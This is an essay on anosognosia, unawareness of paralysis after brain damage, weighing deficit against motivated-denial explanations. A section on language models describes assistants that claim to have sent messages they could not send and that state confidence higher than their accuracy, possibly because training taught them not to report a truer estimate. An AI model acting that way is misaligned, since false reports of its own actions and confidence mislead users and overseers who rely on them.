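# Motivated denial or cognitive deficit: explaining unawareness in brain-injured patients and overconfidence in language models

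## Unawareness of one's own deficits, in patients and in language models

Anosognosia is unawareness of one's own neurological deficit after brain damage. The best-known form is unawareness of hemiplegia, the paralysis of one side of the body, typically after a stroke. For example, a doctor asks a woman with a paralysed left arm to clap. The arm does not move, but she says that she has clapped. *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions*, a 2025 systematic review, places patients like her at the severe end of the disorder, where people do not acknowledge their paralysis even after an examination has demonstrated it, and some report movements that never took place. *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro, 2025) reports that others say they can grasp objects, walk or climb stairs.

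Neurologists and psychoanalysts have disagreed for a century about why such patients say these things. One view is that the damage has removed something the patient would need to notice the paralysis. Another is that the patient registers the paralysis at some level but cannot bear to know about it. A similar question now arises about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which sometimes give a wrong answer with complete confidence or report having done a task they have no means of doing.

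### Babinski's patients

The French neurologist Joseph Babinski proposed the word "anosognosia" to the Neurological Society of Paris on 11 June 1914, and described two women with left hemiplegia in *Contribution to the study of the mental disorders in hemiplegia* (1914). *Anosognosia and denial after right hemisphere stroke* (Azouvi and Peskine, 2012) quotes the case of one woman whose intellect and emotions were largely intact, but who never complained of her paralysis or even mentioned it. When the doctor asked her to move her left arm, she stayed still and silent, as though he had been talking to somebody else. The second woman said that it was not as if she were paralysed. One of Babinski's patients did complain about an old phlebitis (an inflamed vein).

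Other doctors had seen the phenomenon before Babinski, mostly in blind patients. *Un siècle après Babinski, faut-il toujours parler d'anosognosie ?*, Viader's short history of the term, sets out two of these earlier reports. In the 1890s, the Austrian neuropsychiatrist Gabriel Anton wrote that his patients were mentally blind to their defects and so unable to judge them. In 1893, Dejerine and Vialet described a man who could no longer see anything and who "does not want to admit" his blindness. Anton's wording concerns a patient's ability to know about a deficit, while the French wording concerns willingness to admit it, although Dejerine and Vialet did not discuss the point further.

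Langer and Bogousslavsky (2025) point out in *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* that Babinski left out patients with dementia or marked intellectual decline. Someone whose reasoning is generally impaired will misjudge many things, so their failure to notice a paralysis would need no special explanation. Babinski's patients could talk sensibly about the rest of their lives, which made their unawareness harder to explain.

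Accounts differ on how firmly Babinski ruled out pretence. Viader, relying on the 1914 talk, says Babinski asked whether the condition was feigned or real and did not clearly decide; Babinski's definition covers patients who do not know, or seem not to know, that they are paralysed. Langer and Bogousslavsky write that he ultimately concluded the condition was neither feigned nor dissimulated. Both accounts may be right, since he returned to the subject in 1918 and 1923.

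He also hinted that the unawareness might benefit the patient. Langer and Bogousslavsky report that the families thought it providential and asked the doctors to leave their relatives undisturbed. Some of the patients had also been very afraid, for many years, of exactly the paralysis they now seemed to ignore. Gainotti (2026), in *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial*, reads this mismatch as a sign of motive, an idea that Edwin Weinstein and Robert Kahn developed into a full theory in the 1950s. Neither observation is strong evidence of motive by itself. A symptom may spare someone distress without having arisen for that purpose. Many people dread paralysis, and one would want to know how many of the stroke patients who *do* recognise their hemiplegia had dreaded it just as much.

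### Unawareness, denial and indifference

Plain unawareness is easy to confuse with active denial. The first of Babinski's women showed plain unawareness. She did not mention her paralysis, and when asked to move the arm, she did not respond. A patient in active denial asserts the opposite of the truth, saying "I can move it" or "I have just clapped". Active denial can also be physical. *Caloric Vestibular Stimulation Reduces the Directional Bias in Representational Neglect* (2020), a study of patients with damage to the right side of the brain, describes a man who was asked whether he could move his left hand. He took hold of it with his right and shook it vigorously. The word "active" describes what the patient says or does, not why. An active denier may sincerely believe what he says, and the belief may come from a purely cognitive fault.

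Indifference to a known deficit is different from unawareness of it. Babinski named this indifference anosodiaphoria in the same 1914 talk, after noticing hemiplegic patients who knew they were paralysed but treated it as a trivial discomfort. A woman in the 2020 study, pressed about her arm, said that it was hard to get moving, "but anyway I'm not left-handed". She was roughly right about her arm, but she seemed to lack the concern one would expect.

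Awareness can also be partial in ways that none of these labels describe. A patient may admit to the paralysis but not grasp its consequences; Anton had already noted that someone can acknowledge a hemiplegia and then try to walk or knit. Langer and Bogousslavsky also cite patients with the reverse pattern, who show awareness of the limitation in the moment but don't acknowledge it in an interview. Awareness is often selective as well. Some patients deny a weak arm while accurately describing their language or visual problems, and in Azouvi and colleagues' study of 206 patients, unawareness of paralysis and unawareness of visual loss were only weakly correlated.

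### Diagnosis and frequency

Clinicians diagnose anosognosia mainly by interviewing the patient. Edoardo Bisiach and colleagues published the standard interview in 1986. The examiner first asks a general question about the patient's complaints, then asks specifically about limb strength, and finally demonstrates the paralysis using routine neurological examination techniques. The score reflects how much prompting the patient needed to acknowledge the paralysis.

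| Score | When the patient acknowledges the paralysis |
|---|---|
| 0 | Spontaneously, after the general question |
| 1 | After a specific question about limb strength |
| 2 | Only after the examiner has demonstrated it |
| 3 | Never |

Researchers commonly draw the line between 1 and 2, as the lesion study *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome* (2019) does. A lower cut-off could count fully aware patients as anosognosic, because a patient may not mention her arm at first if something else, such as pain, bothers her more. Even the usual cut-off includes some odd cases, such as the woman who was "not left-handed". She received a 2 and would count as anosognosic, although her trouble looks more like indifference.

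A later interview by Anna Berti and colleagues adds a direct confrontation, in which the examiner asks the patient to touch the examiner's hand with her paralysed one and then asks, "Have you done it?" In *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, Besharati, Forkel, Kopelman and colleagues (2014) apply the scoring by giving 1 to a patient who denies the impairment but admits that she did not reach the hand, and 2 to one who does not admit even that. This separates a wrong general belief about the arm from a wrong report of what just happened.

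Other tests don't rely on conversation. In the Visual Analogue Test for Anosognosia, the patient looks at drawings of two-handed and two-footed actions and rates how well he could do each one. A caregiver also rates the patient's ability, and the gap between the two ratings measures how severe the unawareness is.

How common is it? Beccherle and colleagues give a range from 15 to 54.1 per cent, for a disorder that researchers have traditionally tied to damage in the right hemisphere. Hulbig (2026), in *The neurological implications of metacognition*, gives 10 to 18 per cent of acute stroke patients with weakness on one side. A spread that wide needs explaining, and much of it comes down to when the researchers asked. Vocat and Vuilleumier followed 58 patients and found anosognosia in 32 per cent at three days, 18 per cent at one week and 5 per cent at six months. Two larger studies that Azouvi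 and Peskine summarise point the same way, and they used the same questionnaire, that of Bisiach. Among unselected acute patients in Copenhagen, 36 per cent of those with right-hemisphere strokes were anosognosic; in French rehabilitation units, where patients arrive later, the figure was 17 per cent. (Rehabilitation units also select their patients, so time may not account for the whole difference.)

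Estimates of how common unawareness is also depend on the method. Interviews work badly with people who have lost language, and the test with drawings has found cases after left-hemisphere strokes that interviews had missed. In one Swedish-led population study, about a fifth of the patients could not complete the questionnaire. The condition also fluctuates, so a patient may answer correctly and then deny the paralysis a few minutes later. Beccherle and colleagues describe a learning effect when the interview is repeated, in which patients pick up the expected answers and their scores improve whether or not their awareness does. Taken together, the acute studies suggest that roughly a fifth to a third of patients have the condition in the first days after a right-hemisphere stroke. The proportion falls steeply over the following months.

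### Language models that overclaim

A language model asked for the birth date of a little-known scientist may give an exact day, month and year, all wrong, in the same tone it uses to give the boiling point of water. An assistant with no connection to a mail program may say it has sent a message when a user asks it to. As with the clap, the assistant is reporting an act that never happened.

The way developers make these systems helps show where such answers could come from. A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. The program picks a piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. In *pretraining*, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, and at each position an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the piece that came next slightly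 more probable. After this stage alone, a model continues documents, so it may well follow an exam question with another exam question rather than an answer.

*Post-training* is all the training that comes after that. In some of it, the model writes a solution to a maths problem or a piece of code, software checks the result, and training makes the successful kind of attempt more probable. Another part is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which has three steps. First, human raters compare pairs of answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then fit a second model, the *reward model*, to these choices, so that it gives each answer a score that predicts what raters would prefer. Usually, equal scores mean that a rater is equally likely to pick either answer, and a lead of one point means that a rater would pick the higher-scoring answer about 73 per cent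 of the time. Finally, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well. The score can reflect anything the raters like, including answers that sound sure, if they prefer those.

A model's *stated confidence* is the probability of being correct that it gives when asked, either in words ("fairly certain") or as a number. This can differ from how sure the model sounds. A model may give the scientist's birth date without hedging, then put the chance that the date is right at 40 per cent when the user asks. That would be closer to a score of 1 than to a score of 3 in Bisiach's interview.

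*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 of its answers 90 per cent confidence, and 42 of those (70 per cent) are right. It gives the other 40 answers 50 per cent confidence, and 20 are right. The model is overconfident by 20 points on the first group and well calibrated on the second. Over the whole set, its average confidence is 74 per cent and its accuracy is 62 per cent. Psychologists do much the same with people. Hulbig lists confidence ratings among the measures of metacognition, the knowledge and monitoring of one's own thinking, and describes anosognosia as the most dramatic failure of metacognition. Good calibration doesn't necessarily mean much insight. A model that is right half the time and gives every answer 50 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't distinguish right answers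 from wrong ones.

A model can also decline to answer, for instance by replying "I don't know", which is called *abstention*. If the model above abstained on the 40 questions where its confidence was lowest, it would make 18 errors instead of 38, but it would also give 20 fewer correct answers. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm an error does.

The comparison with patients has limits. A stroke patient had working knowledge of her arm until the stroke, whereas a model may never have had an accurate estimate of its own abilities. Nor does an overconfident answer give any reason to suppose that the model is distressed. But in both cases, the same words can be produced because knowledge is missing or because something keeps it from being acknowledged. The man who shook his left hand with his right acted consistently with his denial, since he also could not understand why nobody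 helped him get up to walk. Azouvi and Peskine mention other patients who deny any weakness yet stay in hospital and never try to leave their chair on their own, as if they knew at some level that they were paralysed. A model that states 90 per cent confidence and is right 70 per cent of the time might likewise have no better estimate, or it might have one that its training has taught it not to report.

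## What a deficit explanation claims and what a motivational explanation claims

Esmerelda, a patient of the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran, told him she could use her left arm. He asked her to point at him with it, but her hand didn't move. When he asked whether she was pointing, she said she had severe arthritis in her shoulder and couldn't move the arm because it hurt. On other occasions she said she had never been very ambidextrous. Porcher (2015), in *Can Anosognosia Vindicate Traditionalism About Self-Deception?*, retells her case because healthy people who deceive themselves make similar excuses.

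Esmerelda would be *lying* if she knew that her arm was paralysed and wanted Ramachandran to think otherwise. In *defensive denial* she would be sincere, because an unconscious process would be keeping the distressing knowledge from her. *Self-deception* is the broader, everyday notion of coming to believe something false, against the evidence, because of what one wants or fears. It could work through *motivational bias* alone, if her wish for a healthy arm affected which evidence she noticed and how much proof she demanded, without her having any hidden knowledge of the paralysis.

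A deficit explanation gives her wishes no role. The deficit may be *missing information*, if signals about the arm never reach the parts of the brain that would use them. It may be *failed monitoring*, if her brain doesn't compare the movement she intended with the one that took place. Or it may be *failed evaluation*, if she registers that something is wrong but cannot use it to reject her old belief that the arm works.

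We can't tell from the arthritis answer which of these is right. Neurologists call such answers confabulation. Hirstein, in *Self-Deception and Confabulation*, describes it as a false or irrelevant answer, given as if the patient were trying to cover up the deficit. He says it also often occurs in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and in "split-brain" patients, whose hemispheres have been surgically disconnected. A split-brain patient may invent a reason for an action whose real cause reached only the right hemisphere. The patient usually has no painful truth to hide in such cases, so an excuse can sound defensive even when the patient isn't motivated to deny anything.

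### Does self-deception need a hidden true belief?

Philosophers long modelled self-deception on one person deceiving another. If Ann deceives Bob, she knows the truth and intends him to believe something false. Two problems arise when the deceiver and the deceived are the same person, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) calls the static and the dynamic paradox. The static paradox is that the self-deceiver must believe a claim and its opposite at the same time. The dynamic paradox is that she must carry out her own plan to deceive herself without seeing through it.

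Some philosophers keep the model by dividing the mind into parts. David Pears proposed a subsystem that works like a separate person and stops the main system from noticing that its belief is irrational. Donald Davidson thought that a boundary between the two conflicting beliefs was enough. Defensive denial has much the same structure, and it raises an awkward question that Porcher takes from the philosopher Tamar Gendler: if the hidden part knows the truth and is upset by it, why would it help to make another part believe the opposite?

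Alfred Mele drops both the intention and the hidden belief. On his account, four conditions are together sufficient for self-deception:

- The belief is false.
- The person treats evidence that bears on it in a way that some motive has biased.
- This biased treatment causes the belief, and does so in the ordinary way, not through some freak chain of events.
- The evidence the person has supports the opposite belief better.

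In 2012 he added that the person consciously sees a significant chance that the belief is false, and mistakenly thinks her own reasoning is properly critical. The encyclopedia's example is Allison, who wants so much for her daughter not to have learning difficulties that she misreads the evidence of them. She can do this without ever having believed that her daughter has them.

Mele argues that a wish can bias judgement without an intention behind it, because people test ideas in a way that avoids the mistakes they would find worst. Suppose that Esmerelda would find it nine times as bad to believe wrongly that she is paralysed as to believe wrongly that she is healthy. If *p* is the probability of paralysis on her evidence, believing herself healthy has an expected loss of *p* × 1, and believing herself paralysed has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × 9. The first is smaller until *p* reaches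 0.9. She would therefore go on thinking her arm was fine even with an 80 per cent chance that it was not, without any part of her hiding the truth. This account also partly answers José Luis Bermúdez's objection that strong desires often don't affect our beliefs and a theory of bias should explain why. Someone can want a bridge to be safe without being biased towards believing it is, because wrongly believing it safe would still be dangerous.

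A deficit theorist would object that Esmerelda does not meet the fourth of Mele's conditions for self-deception. The examiner has overwhelming evidence of paralysis. But if Esmerelda cannot feel the arm and barely attends to that side of her body, her own evidence may be much weaker, and she may be reasoning quite fairly from it.

### Levy's argument that some patients hold both beliefs

Neil Levy (2009) used anosognosia to defend part of the older model. Mele had challenged that model's supporters to produce one convincing case of someone believing a claim and its opposite at the same time, and Levy thought that some anosognosic patients were such cases. In Porcher's account, a patient meets Levy's conditions if she believes her limb is healthy, also believes or strongly suspects that it is badly impaired and finds this deeply disturbing, and holds the reassuring belief *because* of the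 disturbing one.

Levy admitted that no single piece of his evidence was conclusive. Running cold water into the ear, which stimulates the balance system, can make anosognosia disappear for a while, and he took what patients said during that time as a sign that they had been aware of the paralysis all along. Porcher replies that this could be hindsight, and that the brain can represent information without the person believing it. Levy also cited a woman with neglect, a failure to attend to one side of space. She said that two drawings of houses looked identical, although the left side of one was on fire, but she reliably chose to live in the other. It is not obvious that this result carries over from neglect to paralysis.

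Other evidence came from Ramachandran's patients. One failed to tie her shoelaces but insisted that she had tied them, and another claimed that his paralysed arm was stronger than his good one. Ramachandran and Levy read the exaggeration as a sign that the patient was fighting something off, but Porcher thinks that confabulation alone would also explain it. Some patients admit the paralysis after gentle prodding, which could mean that the knowledge was available to them all along or that they had just acquired it. They also seem unperturbed by the admission, which is odd if they had been holding off a deeply disturbing thought.

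Porcher concludes that when the evidence about a patient's beliefs conflicts, one should stop assigning her beliefs and describe the underlying processes. That is stronger than necessary, because a patient who says she can walk but never tries to get up behaves rather as though she believed both that she can and that she can't, and a psychologist may reasonably want to know why. But Levy's last condition, the causal one, is the weak point. A patient could have *implicit awareness*, meaning behaviour or emotion that reflects a deficit she denies in words, even if her denial has no motive, for example because damage has cut off what guides her behaviour from what she can report. And on Mele's account, a motive can produce the false belief without implicit awareness. So finding implicit awareness would support defensive denial without establishing it, and failing to find it would not count against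 motivational bias.

### Four places where knowledge could fail

The oldest deficit theory attributes unawareness to a loss of sensation. People normally know where their limbs are without looking because they get signals from muscles and joints. If a stroke destroys this position sense along with the power to move, the patient no longer gets these signals from the arm and may go on assuming that it can move. Langer and Bogousslavsky report that sensory loss may be necessary for anosognosia but is not enough to produce it. Patients can still look at the arm, and several group studies have found that those with the worst sensory loss are not the most likely to be unaware.

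David Levine's *discovery theory* explains why a patient might not notice losing sensation. People aren't automatically aware of a lost function. Most, for example, learn of the blind spot in each eye from a diagram in a book. Levine argued that a patient must likewise discover her paralysis by observing herself and inferring it from what she observes, which she can't do if the stroke has also left her too confused, inattentive or inflexible. The theory fits patients who learn about their paralysis over several days of failed attempts. It less easily explains a clear-headed patient who watches her arm lie still and says that it moved. Langer and Bogousslavsky also note that no particular cognitive deficit always accompanies the condition.

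Kenneth Heilman put the failure earlier, in the *intention to move*. When a healthy person decides to raise an arm, the brain issues a command and also generates an expectation of the movement. A monitoring system, which researchers call a comparator, checks the expectation against the feedback, and a mismatch tells the person that something has gone wrong. Heilman's feedforward theory holds that the damage can abolish the intention. With no attempt there is no expectation, and without an expectation, he wrote, "there will be no discord that leads to discovery". Somebody who has ordered nothing doesn't notice that the parcel is late. This fits the first of Babinski's women, who stayed still and silent when asked to move. It fits less well with patients who report a movement, since they seem to have formed an expectation and mistaken it for the act. For them, other researchers suggest that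 part of the system for planning movement survives and the comparator has failed. (Later predictive-coding accounts keep the comparison between expectation and feedback but give emotion a part in it.)

The *two-factor theory* was designed to explain delusions in general. *Anosognosia and the two-factor theory of delusions* (Davies, Davies and Coltheart, 2005) applies it to anosognosia, since the patient's belief counts as a delusion by the usual definitions. The first factor is an abnormal experience, here the impaired feedback from the paralysed side, which explains why the patient has the false idea. The second is an impaired ability to evaluate beliefs, which explains why she keeps the idea when a doctor holds up the limp arm. On this theory, someone with only the first factor would be puzzled for a while and then work out the truth. One-factor theorists reply that a strange enough experience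 could sustain a delusion by itself. The two-factor theory has an advantage in anosognosia, because many people lose both sensation and movement and know that they have. But it is vague about how evaluation could be impaired enough to protect an absurd belief about an arm, yet leave the same patient sensible about nearly everything else.

### Where a motive could enter the two-factor scheme

Decades of using the arm have already supplied the idea that it works, so no motive is needed for that. But a motive could affect how the patient evaluates the idea. In the earlier example, Esmerelda needed a probability of at least 90 per cent before she accepted that she was paralysed. With normal feedback and a normal view of the arm, her evidence might put the probability at 99 per cent, and she would accept the paralysis despite her wishes. If the brain damage left her evidence at 70 per cent, she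 would deny it. A patient with the same damage but no bias, who accepted whichever belief was more probable, would acknowledge the paralysis.

That example is a *mixed account* because it requires both the damage and the wish. Wishful thinking is common but rarely leads people with undamaged brains to claim that a paralysed arm can clap, and a mixed account would explain why. A motive might also work by discouraging a patient from checking, so that she never gets evidence she could have obtained.

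Whether a given two-factor theory allows a role for motivation depends on what its author means by failed evaluation, the second factor. Lancellotta and Bortolotti (2020), in *Delusions in the Two-Factor Theory*, compare two influential versions and find that they agree about the abnormal experience but differ over the second factor. If that factor is a tendency to weigh evidence unevenly, wishes could influence the weighing, but if it is the loss of a capacity through brain damage, there may be nothing left for a wish to bias.

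### What each explanation predicts

The predictions below are for each explanation taken alone. "Reward" means giving the patient money, or anything else she values, for judging her abilities correctly.

| | Lying | Defensive denial | Motivational bias | Missing information or failed monitoring | Failed evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side of lesion | No difference | No difference | No difference | Depends on where the damaged pathways lie | More cases on the side that supports evaluation |
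| Selectivity | Deficits worth hiding | The most distressing deficits | Distressing deficits with unclear evidence | Deficits whose signals are lost | Many false beliefs, unless an abnormal experience limits them |
| Time course | Lasts while it pays | Fades as the truth becomes bearable | Fades as evidence builds up | Fades as signals return or failures teach the patient | Fades as evaluation recovers |
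| Implicit awareness | Full, conscious knowledge | Required | Possible | Only if another route carries the information | Possible |
| Confrontation | Admission or a new story | Excuses, anger, avoidance | Evidence explained away, up to a point | Surprise, then acceptance | Evidence noted, belief unchanged |
| Reward | Accurate answers | Little change unless the reward outweighs the distress | Improves as mistakes become costlier | No improvement | Little or no improvement |

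The way denial changes over time does little to distinguish the two explanations, because almost any kind of recovery would make it fade. The side of the lesion is more useful, because losing the use of the right arm should be at least as upsetting as losing the use of the left, so a purely motivational explanation gives no reason for denial to differ between the two. Doctors can also look for this difference in patients who haven't had a stroke, by briefly anaesthetising one hemisphere at a time in the Wada test.

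Ramachandran ran a test close to the one in the last row. Over 19 trials, he offered three patients a choice between a one-handed task with a smaller prize and a two-handed task with a larger one. They almost always chose the two-handed task, which they could not do. This is strong evidence against lying, since patients who secretly knew they were paralyzed would have taken the smaller prize. Ramachandran concluded that the patients either had no tacit knowledge of the paralysis or could not use it when choosing. The second possibility is compatible with defensive denial, because an unconscious process that stops patients from reporting what they know might also stop them from using it to choose.

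The experiment is also a weak test of motivational bias. If the larger prize was worth twice as much, a patient who thought she had a 60 per cent chance of managing with two hands was right to try. Losing a small prize also matters little compared with accepting that one's arm is paralysed. A better experiment would raise the stakes in steps and pay patients for predicting their own failures.

### Perplexity and resistance

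Clinicians have put most weight on the row about confrontation. The neuropsychologist George Prigatano, who works mainly with people who have had traumatic brain injuries, distinguishes *impaired self-awareness*, which he attributes to the damage itself, from *denial of disability*, which he regards as a psychological reaction to it. In *Disorders of Behavior and Self-Awareness*, he writes that a patient with impaired self-awareness lacks information about herself. She is perplexed by feedback and considers it with cautious willingness or indifference. A patient in denial partially knows about the problem and actively resists hearing more.

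In 1998 Prigatano and Pamela Klonoff turned these criteria into two rating scales. A clinician marks ten features of impaired self-awareness and ten of denial as present or absent. Prigatano and Sherer (2020), in *Impaired Self-Awareness and Denial During the Postacute Phases*, list typical signs of denial: the patient concedes a memory problem but insists that it doesn't affect his work, calls the tests unfair, or tells the examiner to stop talking about it. They would call a score of seven or more on either scale severe, but they base that figure on their clinical experience, and nobody has validated a cut-off.

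Terneusen, Winkens and colleagues (2021), in *Impaired self-awareness and denial of disability in a community sample*, studied 78 people about three years after their injuries. Raters largely agreed on both scales, with agreement of 0.93 for impaired self-awareness and 0.84 for denial, where 1 is perfect. Ratings of impaired self-awareness rose with the severity of the injury and with poor performance on cognitive tests. Denial ratings had almost no relation to severity, according to figures Prigatano and Sherer give from this study. This is some evidence that the scales measure different things.

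It is less clear whether the denial scale measures a defence. Patients with higher denial scores reported slightly less anxiety (a correlation of −0.22), which Prigatano and Sherer would expect if denial protects people from anxiety. But people who sincerely think they are fine also have less to be anxious about. In more direct tests, Terneusen and colleagues found no correlation between denial scores and either avoidant coping or their measures of defence mechanisms. An earlier study of 27 patients by Kortte and colleagues did find more avoidant coping among those who scored higher on denial. Both samples probably missed the most determined deniers. Only 42 per cent of the people Terneusen and colleagues approached took part, and some who declined did not want to discuss their disabilities.

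Prigatano also looked for a physical marker by measuring how fast patients could tap a finger. Twelve of the 15 patients with mainly impaired self-awareness were slow, compared with eight of the 15 in the denial group. A gap of four patients could easily arise by chance in groups this small. He reports a highly significant difference, but it comes from comparing three groups together, and the third consisted of people who wrongly believed they had brain damage.

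One of Prigatano's own cases shows how the criteria can mislead. A 34-year-old man who had injured the underside of his frontal lobes in a fall at work seemed to be in denial. He was combative, insisted that he was perfectly fine, told the doctors that he probably had the flu, and tried to leave the hospital against their advice. About a year later, when Prigatano went through the brain scans with him in psychotherapy, he broke into tears and said that the injury seemed real to him for the first time. Prigatano suspects that the man had never been avoiding the knowledge, since he had not noticed anything wrong in his own experience. Anyone who felt well and was told to stay in hospital with a brain injury might argue too. Resistance shows that a patient rejects what the doctor says, but a sincere, purely cognitive mistake could also lead to that.

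Kortte and colleagues found that the two kinds of problem also occur together in the same patients, and clinicians disagree about what some signs mean. Levy and Ramachandran treated extravagant claims as hints of a motive. Brain injury guidance in Psychiatric Times (2026) still separates anosognosia from denial, but it lists confabulation as a sign of anosognosia. Esmerelda's claim about arthritis could therefore support either explanation.

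The distinction matters for treatment. Prigatano and Sherer advise giving an unaware patient meaningful tasks that let her discover her limits, with feedback when she falls short. For a patient in denial, they advise avoiding such tasks and working on the distress first. Patients' responses to these treatments might distinguish the two groups better than their first reactions to bad news, but Prigatano and Sherer knew of no study relating denial to the course or outcome of rehabilitation.

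## The theory of defensive denial

Psychodynamic theories, which descend from Freud's psychoanalysis, explain behaviour by unconscious wishes and fears and the mind's defences against them. The psychiatrist Paul Schilder applied them to anosognosia in Vienna in the early 1920s. Phelps (2014) explains in *Blind to Their Blindness*, a history of the diagnosis, that Schilder thought a brain lesion could never account for the unawareness by itself and that a "wish not to know" always lay behind it. He saw this wish in how a patient turned her eyes, head and thoughts away from the affected side of her body.

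Schilder called this *organic repression*. In Freud's theory, repression keeps an unacceptable idea out of consciousness. Schilder used the word more loosely, for pushing an experience into the background, and he thought this required both a brain mechanism and a mechanism of repression. Accounts differ on how psychological he meant it to be. Langer and Bogousslavsky describe it as closer to an instinct to overlook the paralysed side, while Phelps gives the patient's attitude more weight. The turning away is ambiguous in any case, because patients with neglect also turn away from the left as a result of damage that has disturbed their attention.

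In 1924 Schilder and his colleague Heinz Hartmann examined Hermine H., a young woman who had fallen off her bicycle and hit her head hard on the pavement. As she came round in hospital, she denied the fall. She said she was lying on someone's camp bed and had a white wrap on her head because she had washed her hair. The doctors held up a mirror and asked whether she was wearing a bandage. She said it was a towel. They asked what one calls a towel that covers a wound. She said it was only a clean hand towel, but then added that "under the bandage is a small hand towel". Schilder and Hartmann took her use of the word "bandage" as a sign that she had some awareness of her injury and was determined to protect herself from that knowledge.

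But the doctors had just used the word "bandage", so she may have picked it up from them. She had also only recently regained consciousness after a serious head injury, and people in that state say odd things without defending themselves against anything. Schilder had a philosophical reason to expect hidden knowledge, which may be why one word seemed enough to him. He followed Edmund Husserl and Max Scheler, who held that an experience can recede to the edge of awareness but can't vanish from the mind altogether. If they were right, Hermine H. must have known about her wound at some level, whatever she said about towels, but the case itself offers little evidence for their view.

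Kurt Goldstein, a German neurologist and psychiatrist who treated soldiers with head wounds during the First World War, described what he called the *catastrophic reaction*. Prigatano's *Disturbances in higher order consciousness encountered in neuropsychological rehabilitation and assessment* explains the term as the emotional reaction of patients who discover during rehabilitation that they can't do something they used to do with ease. Such an upsetting discovery could give patients a reason not to know about their deficits, since they would be better off, at least for a while, if they never made it. Goldstein's *Functional Disturbances in Brain Damage* (1974) also distinguishes symptoms caused directly by damage from the person's reaction to the defect, and the theory of defensive denial classifies anosognosia as a reaction.

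### Weinstein and Kahn

Edwin Weinstein ran an American army neuropsychiatric centre during the Second World War. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York in the early 1950s, he and Robert Kahn studied patients with brain disease who denied being ill. They published their full theory in *Denial of Illness* (1955).

Weinstein and Kahn thought that everyone has a motive to deny illness, so they had to explain why only some patients do it. They asked relatives and close associates what each patient had been like before the illness. They found that patients with anosognosia had used denial to cope more often than patients who were aware of their deficits, according to Formica, De Salvo and colleagues (2022) in *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia*. Langer and Bogousslavsky add that Weinstein and Kahn traced the denial to perfectionism, intolerance of defects and a view of illness as weakness.

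They distinguished explicit from implicit forms of denial. Weinstein, Salazar and Jones, in *Behavioral Consequences of Traumatic Brain Injury*, a much later chapter for military doctors, give a sense of the range. Some patients flatly deny that anything is wrong, or put a weak leg down to a sprained ankle or laziness. Some claim that the accident happened to another person. Less directly, a patient may admit to the disability but speak of it as "he" or "it", or make jokes and puns about it. (Implicit *denial* means disowning a deficit without saying so, and should not be confused with implicit *awareness* of a deficit that the patient denies.)

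Weinstein and Kahn also held that denial is a way of adapting to stress, and that its content is symbolic. The later chapter describes a 42-year-old supply officer whose jeep had overturned in Korea. The injury left him with a slightly weak right arm and mild trouble with speaking, reading and writing. When doctors asked what had happened to him, he repeatedly said that he had been an intelligence officer investigating two Communist colleagues. He said he had written everything out for a court-martial to read, and that any jury "in the right senses" would send the men to prison for 40 years. Weinstein and his co-authors interpret his references to intelligence, reading, writing and right senses as signs that he knew about impairments he didn't otherwise acknowledge. Later the hospital refused to let him visit his wife. He looked angry but said nothing, and the next day his story included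 a threat to shoot a man for giving food to Communists.

Another of their patients was a 21-year-old soldier from Massachusetts who had lost his left arm in a car accident. He denied this and said he was in "Coolidge Memorial Hospital" in Georgia, a name he had put together from a hospital and a bridge near his home. Over two months he moved the imaginary hospital north through North Carolina and Virginia to Washington, where he finally identified it as Walter Reed, the hospital he had been in all along. At the same time he admitted that his arm was gone. The chapter's explanation is that he had clung to the name to keep hold of his identity. He may have given up both beliefs because he no longer needed them, but his brain was also recovering during those two months, which could have corrected both mistakes.

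### What they thought the brain damage did

In Weinstein and Kahn's theory, a wish to be well was not enough on its own. Brain damage made it possible for a patient to deny something so obvious, while personality and stress affected whether she did so and what she said. They also studied brain function. Weinstein, Kahn and Sugarman (1953) described a procedure for studying alterations in it, and none of 50 control patients showed the changes they reported with this procedure.

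According to Langer and Bogousslavsky, explanations based on emotional denial dominated the field for more than three decades. Prigatano thinks the influence of these explanations was partly bad, because neurologists became less interested in denial after reading that it was a way of coping rather than a direct result of the brain disorder.

Weinstein later moved somewhat closer to those neurologists' view. He came to believe that disrupted connections in the brain cause anosognosia and also weaken the patient's sense of what matters emotionally, while the patient expresses an "inner" reality in metaphors. He and Friedland accepted that motive alone could not adequately explain why anosognosia follows damage to the right hemisphere more often than the left. According to the military chapter, the damage is usually extensive, and in anosognosia for hemiplegia it usually includes both the frontal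 and parietal lobes. Weinstein still held to the symbolic interpretations, but his later view is close to a mixed account.

### The argument and its premises

Weinstein and Kahn's case for a motive comes down to this:

1. Denial protects the patient from distress.
2. Patients who deny their illness were already inclined to deny illness before the brain damage.
3. What they say has a personal meaning connected with the disability.
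4. Therefore the denial is motivated.

The three premises don't prove the conclusion, but if they were all true and nothing else explained them equally well, it would be reasonable to believe the conclusion.

The second premise is the most distinctive, since a theory based only on brain damage gives no reason to expect it. The evidence for it is what relatives remembered after the illness had begun. A wife who has just heard her husband insist that his paralysed arm is fine may suddenly recall that he always refused to see a doctor. Suppose 30 of 60 anosognosic patients and 30 of 60 aware patients had really been habitual deniers. If the relatives of ten more anosognosic patients reinterpreted the past in this way, interviewers would count 40 deniers against 30, and personality would seem to matter when it didn't. The comparison was also not blind, and interviewers who know which patients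 are in denial can easily press harder for stories of earlier denial. When the brain disease came on slowly, what the family remembers as character may have been an early symptom.

Even if these memories are accurate, the trait may affect only how patients express their unawareness, rather than whether they have it. Someone who has always brushed off illness may be more likely to tell a doctor "I'm fine", while a less stoical patient who is equally unaware may just look puzzled.

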